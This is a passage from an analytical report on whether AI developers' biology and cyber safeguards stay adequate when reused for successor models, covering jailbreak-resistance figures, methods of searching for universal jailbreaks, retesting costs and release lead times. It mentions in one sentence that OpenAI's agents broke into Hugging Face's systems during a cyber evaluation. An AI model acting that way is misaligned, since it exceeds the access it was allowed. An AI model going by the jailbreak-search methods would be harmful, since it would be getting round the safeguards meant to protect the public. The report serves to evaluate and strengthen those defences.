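| Severe biology requests handled safely | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 98.5% |
| Dual-use biology requests handled safely | 92.6% | 91.1% | 97.0% | 98.0% | 96.2% |
| Harmless biology requests not refused | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| High-risk biology jailbreaks resisted | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
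| Severe biology jailbreaks resisted | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |

The last two rows exaggerate the improvement, because OpenAI had its attacker models write those jailbreaks to defeat earlier models. However, half of the jailbreaks came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, so the improvement was more than memorisation of particular attacks.

OpenAI describes the releases as sharing "a common monitor design" rather than the same monitor models. The reasoning model examines a conversation if either the updated text classifier or the activation classifier flags it. If the thresholds stay the same, adding a second classifier can only increase the share of biology conversations that reach the reasoning model, but it also adds to the cost.

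OpenAI reports the performance of Astra's two stages together, whereas the 2025 cards gave separate figures for each stage. The test sets also differ. For both reasons, a difference between the 2025 and 2026 recall figures does not show whether the monitor improved or declined.

SecureBio provided a more useful comparison by running its BioTIER prompts on Astra with the safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thinks a model should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused more harmless requests, 4.7% instead of 1%, which is a substantial burden for biologists.

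GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts. OpenAI reports new refusal rates for them but refers readers to the GPT-5.6 card for the monitor, so it asserts that the monitor carries over without giving new evidence. The risk of relying on the earlier results is probably modest here, because GPT-6 Sol is about as capable in biology as GPT-5.6 Sol. For example, the two scored 0.534 and 0.529 on a test of predicting whether altered virus shells will assemble. But similar ability does not guarantee that the monitor will work equally well on both models' answers.

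OpenAI describes three different amounts of reuse. For GPT-5, it kept the trained monitor models. For Astra, it kept the design and updated the parts. For GPT-6 Sol and Luna, it kept a set of safeguards, some of which it may have had to retrain. From these descriptions, outsiders can tell that the software itself stayed the same only for GPT-5.

OpenAI's statements about protecting model weights are harder to assess. *ChatGPT Agent*, a commentary by someone who analyses AI companies' safety claims, criticises OpenAI for not saying whether it had met its own security standard for High models, and adds that outsiders could hardly check such a claim. Three weeks later, the GPT-5 card repeated the description of security controls almost word for word. This gap in the public evidence is important because anyone who stole the weights could bypass the monitor and the account controls.

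### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

Google's published error rates for activation probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash concern cyberattacks. They don't show how many dangerous biology requests such a probe would miss or whether it would stay accurate on Gemini 3 or a later model.

Outside tests give some indication of how later models behave. In *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization*, Richter (2026) gave four models 73 harmless science and technology prompts written as if by a novice. Gemini 3 Pro Thinking and Meta's Muse Spark Thinking scored very high on the quantitative tasks. ChatGPT 5.2 was partly useful but gave thin answers. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the sparsest answers and apparently refused some requests by mistake.

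This could mean that Google's and Meta's safeguards are more precise or merely looser, and harmless prompts can't show which. The experiment also tested whole products, so it doesn't show whether a sparse answer came from the model's training, an external filter or a general preference for short answers.

Similarly, the top score that xAI's Grok 4.20 received in the protein-design tests by Weidener and colleagues measures the product as a whole. To find out whether the safeguard responsible came from its predecessor, a tester would need to know which filters ran on each model.

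Refusal rates don't show whether a developer reused its safeguards, because two successive models can have the same rate even if the developer rebuilt every safeguard in between. Developers would provide the most informative evidence by naming the safeguard component, stating whether they retrained it, and reporting its error rates on the old and new models' answers to the same requests. Anthropic's comparison of four classifier systems and OpenAI's 2025 system cards each provide part of this. Anthropic reports attackers' success rates but changed several things between tests, while OpenAI names the component it kept for GPT-5 but gives no new recall figure.

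### Why open-weight models can't inherit server-side safeguards

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can run the model on their own computers. Their requests don't pass through the developer's servers, so the developer can't monitor them or close users' accounts. If someone discovers a universal jailbreak, the developer can fix the next version but can't force anyone to replace the copies they already have.

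The effects of data filtering and refusal training remain in every copy of OpenAI's gpt-oss weights. But anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune them to weaken the refusals. Undoing the filtering is also possible, but harder, because the attacker has to supply the missing knowledge.

OpenAI therefore had to assess what gpt-oss could do after a determined attacker had modified it. In its 2025 study of worst-case risks, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and found it still weaker than o3, which OpenAI did not treat as High. The argument for release thus depended on the model's limited ability, and strong server-side safeguards could not have substituted for that. A successor to gpt-oss would need the same kind of test, because a more capable model could fail it even if OpenAI reused every data filter and refusal example.

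Developers can publish a monitor along with a model. OpenAI describes the reasoning model in Astra's monitor as similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, a published model that classifies content according to written rules. Meta also publishes its Llama Guard classifiers. A hospital or software company that hosts an open model can run one of these classifiers alongside it and replace the classifier when a better version appears. This helps honest operators protect their services from malicious users, but it does not protect against an attacker who runs the model privately and leaves the classifier out.

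## Testing whether inherited safeguards are still sufficient

A safeguard can work exactly as well on a successor model as on its predecessor and still be inadequate, because each failure now gives the attacker more. A rough formula is

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of bypass × harm added by each bypass.

The figures in this table are invented.

| | Attempts per year | Chance of bypass | Harm per bypass | Expected harm |
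|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1,000 | 1% | 1 | 10 |
| Stronger model, same safeguard | 1,000 | 1% | 5 | 50 |
| Stronger model, better safeguard | 1,000 | 0.2% | 5 | 10 |
| The same, with twice as many attempts | 2,000 | 0.2% | 5 | 20 |

If a bypass provides five times as much help, a 1% chance of bypass has to fall to 0.2% to keep the expected harm constant. OpenAI's biology monitor for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the dangerous content in a deliberately hard test set and missed 5.2%. To offset a doubling of harm per bypass, its successor would have to catch about 97.4% of equally hard cases.

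A stricter target also takes more testing to verify. A developer needs about 300 independent attacks that all fail to show that the chance of bypass is below 1%, and about 1,500 to show that it is below 0.2%. Testing therefore has to increase with the model's abilities, even if the safeguard stays the same.

The jailbreak tax can be tiny in cybersecurity too. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, under the best universal jailbreak OpenAI had found by automated search, and 83.6% without the jailbreak. With blocking on, the same attack succeeded 10.0% of the time at first and never after OpenAI added further protections.

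The formula is too simple in two ways. First, it treats attempts as independent, but someone who finds a universal jailbreak can keep getting answers until the developer blocks it. That attacker's success depends on how long the jailbreak takes to find and how long it keeps working. In an example safety case that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in May 2025, a hypothetical developer accounts for this by measuring how much effort red-teamers need to evade the safeguards, then estimating how many real attackers that effort would deter.

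Second, the harm added by a bypass depends on what the attacker could get elsewhere. If a rival's model gives the same help with weaker safeguards, breaking the better-protected one adds little. However, if every developer reasoned this way, none would have to improve its safeguards. AISI believes strong safeguards on the most capable models can still delay misuse while society prepares.

### What developers' frameworks require

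Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks all call for a new assessment when a model is substantially more capable. They leave the developer to judge whether a change is large enough to need one and which safeguard tests to repeat.

Under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since February 2026, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. In each report, it assesses the models' abilities, the threats and the safeguards together. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it has to explain how that model changes the analysis, but it could rely on old test results if it thinks they still apply.

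The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model that the company plans to release. It also covers smaller updates that prove unexpectedly capable, and changes, such as new fine-tuning access, that mean an earlier safeguards report no longer reasonably applies. An internal group reviews the evidence and advises on whether the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. OpenAI reports that this group found the cyber safeguards for GPT-5.5 sufficient.

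OpenAI has also reassessed variants of a released model. Before launching GPT-5.6-Cyber, it tested the variant's hacking abilities and again rated it High but not Critical, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). An August update to GPT-5.6 got its own safety report, with a section on jailbreaks. But under the framework, OpenAI was still able to reuse the ChatGPT agent monitor on GPT-5 without measuring the monitor's recall again.

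The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a risk assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. Later versions of that model need another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. If a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels for misuse, then before making it generally available, Google has to make a case that its safeguards are adequate. It should then update that case as red-teaming and its understanding of the threats develop.

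A safeguard can become weaker even when none of these capability triggers applies. If an update shifts an activation probe's scores without changing the model's abilities, the probe may miss far more attacks. A rule that requires retesting only when a model gains new abilities would not require a retest in this case.

### The EU exemption for similar models

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has a more explicit rule about reusing an earlier assessment. The code is voluntary, and signatories use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For each type of severe risk, a developer may classify a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

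The reference model must normally have been through the code's full process of risk assessment and mitigation, and the developer must know enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. There must also be no good reason to think that its risks are unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different ways for it to cause harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error.
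- There are no known differences in its design, abilities, uses or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk.

If the model qualifies, the developer can skip the independent outside evaluation that the code otherwise requires. If the model qualifies for every risk identified, the developer can also skip the update on its most capable model that it would otherwise send to the EU's AI Office at least every six months. In both cases, the developer still has to do its own risk assessment.

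If the reference model loses its status, for example because new evidence shows that its risks are unacceptable, the developer has six months to find another suitable reference model or complete the work that the exemption let it skip. A material change to the new model can also make it ineligible for the exemption.

Few flagship models would qualify for the exemption, since they usually score higher than their predecessors. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 3.5 percentage points higher than Mythos 5.1 on protein design, even though Anthropic considered the two only modestly different in biology. Cheaper models are more likely to qualify. GPT-6 Sol, for example, was about as capable in biology as GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI would have to compare their cyberattack capabilities separately.

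The benchmark condition is a sensible limit on growth in dangerous abilities, but it doesn't measure whether the safeguards still work. Two models with equal biology scores can differ greatly in how easy they are to jailbreak. The third condition covers such a difference only if the developer knows about it, and the developer may have to run the safeguard tests to find out.

### Expert time to find a universal jailbreak

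AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. On the first, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak that worked across biological misuse requests. On the second, the expert had to develop a new one, which took over seven hours, or about 40 times as long. AISI doesn't name the systems, and they may come from different developers, so the comparison doesn't show how an inherited safeguard performed on a newer model.

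AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The extra hours probably deter many casual attackers, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer than its experts. But seven hours is little time for a skilled group that plans to spend months on a weapon. Much of the protection against such a group has to come from detecting attempts, closing accounts and fixing jailbreaks quickly.

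A test result in one category of harm is little evidence about the others. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) described a model that took AISI about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Developers had concentrated their strongest safeguards on biology. If a successor becomes dangerous in a new field, the hours testers needed to break the biology safeguards are no evidence that it is safe in that field.

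More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, scores on hard science questions explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness between models (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mainly to the effort developers put into building and testing them. Developers therefore have no reason to expect a successor's greater intelligence to make up for an ageing safeguard.

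In cybersecurity, AISI's results show no clear improvement between OpenAI's releases. AISI needed about ten hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.3-Codex. It found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, often within hours, and these appeared to preserve the model's abilities. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

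The times testers take to find jailbreaks are hard to compare across releases. For GPT-5.6, AISI could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, and it saw the classifiers' verdicts immediately, while real attackers have none of this access. Testers also get better with practice, so if a jailbreak takes as long to find as last year's, the safeguards may have improved. To compare two releases fairly, a developer would need to give equally experienced testers the same access and the same questions on both.

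### The AI Security Leaderboard

A standardised set of attacks makes such comparisons easier. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran one on several developers' models for the testing group FAR.AI. They used 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. They count a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in one domain.

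They began with 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tried 1,000 random combinations and another 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. To save money, they first tested each combination on eight requests per domain. If it succeeded on at least half, they tested it on 24 more, and they used the full set only if it did well again. Three automated graders checked that each answer complied with the request, was relevant and contained enough of the expected harmful detail.

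| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 in each domain |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 in each domain |

The expert's combinations mostly exploited the same weaknesses as the random ones, but much more often. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones.

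The cost estimates for individual domains assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, screens each combination on eight requests and confirms those that pass on the full set of 103. In an invented example, one combination in 50 is universal, one in ten passes the screen, and each attempt costs 10 cents. The average combination needs 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts, so finding a universal jailbreak takes about 50 × 17.5 = 875 attempts and costs $87.50. Without the screen, it would cost $515. The real calculation also adjusts for jailbreaks that are near-copies of each other.

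The $14,200 is a statistical lower limit for cases where the search found nothing. It applies to an attacker who searches the same way, and someone with a better method might spend less. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, although these can be particularly effective against well-defended models. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

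The results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much the choice of attack matters. Testing for the leaderboard found no universal jailbreak in cybersecurity, while AISI had found some in every round of its own tests. These findings are compatible because AISI had far more access, and OpenAI had since worked on the jailbreaks AISI reported. Timm and colleagues present their test as a minimum standard. Failing it is strong evidence that a safeguard is inadequate, but passing it doesn't show that the safeguard is sufficient.

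The biology results need particular caution. Random search found no universal biology jailbreak on any of the four models in the table, including the two that were easy to break elsewhere. But human reviewers found that the automated graders had missed a third of the successful biology jailbreaks. If the graders missed a third of successes on every combination, a combination that worked on all 72 requests would score only about 67% on average and fail the 75% test. The errors can't be quite that uniform, since the expert combinations included ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. The graders missed only 11% of successful cyber jailbreaks, so finding no universal cyber jailbreaks is stronger evidence.

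Timm and colleagues also tested some predecessors. Grok 4.5 had none of the ten biology jailbreaks found on Grok 4.3, but it had a similar or greater number in each of the other four domains. A developer that retested only biology would have seen a clear improvement and missed the lack of improvement in the other domains. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and their successors all had no universal jailbreaks, so the leaderboard can't show whether Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards became stronger or weaker between releases.

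A good test result can also become outdated when the developer changes a safeguard. The leaderboard tested Fable 5 in mid-July, before Anthropic narrowed its biology classifier in August. The July result is therefore weak evidence about the newer classifier that later Fable models presumably inherited.

### Partial or full retesting

Full retesting is slow and expensive. Four private organisations attacked GPT-5.6's safeguards for more than a month, and OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours on automated attacks. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 twelve weeks after Fable 5, so a month of outside testing would have taken about a third of that time. A developer that repeats every test for every minor update has fewer people to fix the flaws it finds.

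Testing only what changed is reasonable when the developer can identify the change and its effects are limited. For example, a developer that adds a language to a classifier can concentrate on attacks in that language and check that the classifier still works in the others. Both partial and full retesting also take less work when the testers have worked on earlier launches. OpenAI uses the same outside testers for many launches, so they already know its policies and can build on earlier attacks.

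A developer rarely knows in advance what has changed in a new model. New refusal training, for example, can alter the answers that an unchanged monitor has to evaluate. Testing safeguards separately can also mislead. Before the launch of GPT-5.5, expert red-teamers got past the model's own biology refusals, but OpenAI's monitor identified the important jailbreaks and the complete system blocked them. Tests of the refusals alone would have made the system look weaker than it was. Separate tests can also make a system look stronger than it is if two layers each do well but miss the same attacks.

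Attackers improve even if safeguards stay the same. OpenAI says its latest models score close to the maximum on commonly used robustness tests. When it trained an automated attacker called GPT-Red, its earlier models were highly vulnerable to the attacker's prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model reads. Inherited tests for biological misuse can become outdated in the same way, although the GPT-Red result concerns only prompt injection.

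Small changes also add up. If each of five releases gives 10% more help than the one before to a user who bypasses the safeguards, each may look similar to its predecessor, but the fifth gives 61% more help than the original model. A developer should therefore compare a new model with the last one it tested fully, as well as with the previous release.

Full retesting is most justified for a flagship model with more dangerous abilities, or for a release that adds a new medium or agentic product. For a smaller update, a developer can reasonably start with quicker checks. It can run old jailbreaks against the complete system, measure the classifiers' error rates on the new model's answers, and have experienced testers spend a few days looking for new attacks. If any of these checks gives a worse result than before, the developer should do a full retest. It should also do one periodically, even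 when nothing seems to have changed.

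## How much lead time reuse saves

A developer that reuses a safeguard still has to adapt it and test it again for every successor model. Protecting n models in a row costs

B + (a₂ + v₂) + (a₃ + v₃) + … + (aₙ + vₙ).

B is the time it takes to build the initial safeguard, including its first round of testing. For each successor model, adapting the safeguard takes time a and revalidating it takes time v. Building a new safeguard for each of n models would take n × B.

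The formula works for both labour and lead time, but reuse saves different amounts of each because some of the work can be done in parallel.

### A worked example

All the durations in this table are invented. Each task has its own team.

| Task | Weeks if built anew | Weeks if reused |
|---|---|---|
| Write the rules | 6 | 1 |
| Train the classifiers and set thresholds | 4 | 1 |
| Attack the complete system and fix what fails | 6 | 5 |
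| Set up monitoring and account review | 10 | 1 |
| Vet organisations for special access | 12 | 2 |
| **Total work** | 38 | 10 |
| **Lead time** | 16 | 7 |

The first three tasks have to happen in order, because the classifiers need rules and the testers need classifiers to attack. The other two can run alongside them. Lead time is therefore set by the longest chain of dependent tasks, which takes 6 + 4 + 6 = 16 weeks for a new build and 1 + 1 + 5 = 7 weeks with reuse.

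Building safeguards from scratch for each of five models takes 190 weeks of work, while reusing them takes 38 + 4 × 10 = 78, a saving of 59%. Lead time falls from 80 weeks to 16 + 4 × 7 = 44, a saving of 45%. The saving in lead time is smaller because reuse helps least with testing, which is on the longest chain of tasks. Even if the developer could adapt the rules and classifiers instantly, each successor would still need five weeks of lead time.

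The longest chain of tasks can also change. If a successor needs a new access programme that takes 12 weeks to set up, full release takes 12 weeks even if the classifiers are ready sooner. Similarly, with Fable 5, the first verified biologists got access to a Mythos-class model more than two months after the public launch.

Hiring more testers shortens testing only up to a point. Twenty people could repeat the roughly 1,700 hours of attacks on Anthropic's production classifiers in a little over two weeks. But the one attack that got past Anthropic's exchange classifier on every test question took 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks for one person, so a shorter test would probably have missed it.

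Reuse falls behind when each adaptation takes longer than the interval between releases. Suppose one group adapts the safeguards for every successor, needs seven weeks for each, and has to deliver one every five weeks. It falls two weeks further behind with each model, so the fourth is eight weeks late. A second group would clear the backlog, but each model would still take seven weeks.

### Documented build and adaptation times

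Developers rarely publish how long their safeguards took, so most of these figures come from the dates of announcements.

| Work | Kind of work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 protections | First build | Seven months from published plan to launch |
| Retraining an Anthropic classifier | Adaptation | Under three hours with evaluation, sometimes days more to deploy |
| Fable 5's safeguards | Extension of an older design | Less than three months after Mythos Preview |
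| Fable 5's narrower biology classifier | Refinement after launch | Several weeks of work, announced 59 days after launch |
| Outside attacks on GPT-5.6 | Revalidation | More than a month |
| GPT-6 Astra's safeguards | Adaptation and new work | 25 days from first warning to approval |

How long the first build took depends on when one starts counting. Anthropic decided to apply ASL-3 to its next top model only after launching Claude Sonnet 3.7, about three months before Opus 4. It had published the plan four months earlier, and outsiders had been attacking prototype classifiers since 2024. Anthropic said it acted before it had to partly because it expected to revise the protections repeatedly and wanted to start early.

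Much of that build was not specific to any one model. It included more than 100 new security controls, such as limits on how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights and a rule that a second person must approve access to the weights. These controls can protect the next model's weights too. But the staff who maintain them are a continuing expense. At the time, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related roles.

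Anthropic had to do more for Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that in April 2026 the company considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a public Mythos-class model, but released such a model less than three months later. Anthropic describes Fable 5's classifiers as an extension of its earlier ones with extra coverage. Reuse presumably saved some time, but so did the decision to launch before the biology classifier was precise.

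### The delay to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has been more open about delays. On August 7, 2026, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it reached this conclusion the night before, based on tests from the previous few days. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. In Axios's *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about its plans to delay the release.

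Twenty-five days after the warning, on September 1, OpenAI judged the safeguards good enough to release Astra. It confirmed that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen and test the safeguards. It did not say when it would otherwise have released the model, so the delay could be shorter or longer than 25 days.

Only part of this delay concerned misuse. OpenAI was also responding to a break-in by its own agents, which had entered the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. It stopped some frontier training for two weeks to secure its research systems, and it held back a larger training run until August 28. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from this work. The company moved research jobs to more secure systems one at a time and estimated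 that monitoring them added roughly 20% to the computing they used to run models. Those measures mainly guard against models acting without permission, so the time and computing they took shouldn't be counted toward misuse safeguards.

A safeguard also uses extra computing power for as long as the protected model runs. Reusing the safeguard doesn't remove this overhead, but a better design can remove most of it. Anthropic's classifiers added 23.7% to computing use in 2025 and an estimated 1% or so a year later.

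### Release dates in 2026

The time between Anthropic's releases was shorter than the time it took to finish Fable 5's biology classifier. The table leaves out cheaper models such as Claude Haiku 5.5, which came out in October, according to CNA's *Anthropic unveils new Fable, Mythos models as competition heats up*.

| Release | Date | Days since the previous one | Biology classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
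| Fable 5 | June 9 | – | New broad block |
| Opus 5 | July 24 | 45 | Similar to those of Opus 4.8 |
| Fable 5.1 | September 1 | 39 | Fable 5's, after the August update |
| Opus 5.5 | September 22 | 21 | The same as Fable 5.1 |
| Fable 5.2 | November 9 | 48 | The same design, with fewer blocks |

Anthropic narrowed the classifier on August 7, 59 days after launching Fable 5. That is longer than any interval in the table. If one group had started work on June 9 and spent 59 days on each release in turn, the safeguards for Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 would have been 14, 34 and 72 days late, respectively.

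No such backlog formed over the next three releases, because Opus 5 did not use the broad block, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 used the classifier that Anthropic had already retrained. Anthropic had that classifier ready 25 days before the release of Fable 5.1, the next model to need it.

The 59 days also overstate how long the work took. Fable 5 was offline for about 18 of them, and Anthropic describes rewriting the rules and retraining the classifier as taking several weeks. Anthropic could have started testing Opus 5.5 long before Fable 5.1 came out, so the 21 days before Opus 5.5 don't show that it can adapt its safeguards in three weeks.

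### Launching with a broad block

A developer that runs out of lead time can block an entire field, such as biology, release the model for other uses, and narrow the block later. A broad block is quicker to build than a precise one because the classifier only has to recognise biology, without separating dangerous requests from harmless ones. Anthropic launched Fable 5 this way to avoid a delay of weeks or months.

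On average, reusing safeguards is much better for users than delaying the release. Fable 5's classifiers, including those for cybersecurity, triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. A delay would have denied the model to all users, affecting at least 20 times as many sessions. Even a biologist whose requests triggered the classifiers was not directly worse off than under a delay, because an older model would have answered either way.

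The burden still falls on a small group, and it can last much longer than the delay would have. Students and patients waited 59 days for the August update. Researchers without verified access were still waiting when Fable 5.2 came out, 153 days after the first launch, because its classifiers block most biology research tasks, Help Net Security reports. A delay would have given Anthropic a strong commercial reason to finish the classifier quickly. That reason was weaker once the model was on sale to everyone else, although scientists' complaints gave Anthropic another.

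A broad block is also practical only if most customers don't need the blocked field. Anthropic could block nearly all of biology, but no company could block all programming in a model it sells to programmers. OpenAI therefore can't limit the disruption from Astra's cyber safeguards to security researchers. It warned that extra checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including long agent tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

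### One investment or one for each generation

Anthropic's later releases are the best evidence that most lead time is needed only once. Anthropic added no new type of biological protection for Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2, even though it found Mythos 5.1 more capable in biology than Mythos 5. At least eleven major releases have inherited biological safeguards from Opus 4, and only Fable 5 needed a substantial new layer. On this view, a developer needs little new lead time until a model poses a new kind of danger.

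The opposing case is that the danger keeps changing, so a safeguard finished for one generation is incomplete for the next. With Fable 5, Anthropic was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of questions about biological weapons was enough. The evidence from cybersecurity is stronger. OpenAI says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch since February 2026, when it first treated a model as High. Six months later, it still had to delay Astra, even though it could reuse its monitor design and its collection of old jailbreaks.

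Astra also shows that a developer may get too little warning to prepare safeguards early. OpenAI was still preparing safeguards when it announced in 2025 that its models were approaching the High level in biology. In 2026, by contrast, it learned within days that a model it had already built might be at the Critical level in cybersecurity.

In the worked example, the lead time that reuse saves depends heavily on the number of new layers. Suppose a new layer adds 12 weeks to the lead time of the successor that needs it.

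| Successors that need a new layer | Total lead time for five models | Saving compared with building anew |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 44 weeks | 45% |
| 1 of 4 | 56 weeks | 30% |
| 2 of 4 | 68 weeks | 15% |
| 3 of 4 | 80 weeks | None |

Anthropic's biology releases resemble the cases at the top of this table. OpenAI's cyber releases are further down, but reuse probably still saved OpenAI a lot of time, because strengthening a monitor is usually faster than adding a new layer.

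The biology record may look better than it should, because Anthropic itself decides when a model needs more protection. Thezvi fears that its tests might miss the model that crosses the threshold. If they do, some of the lead time that reuse appears to have saved will be time Anthropic should have spent adding protection.
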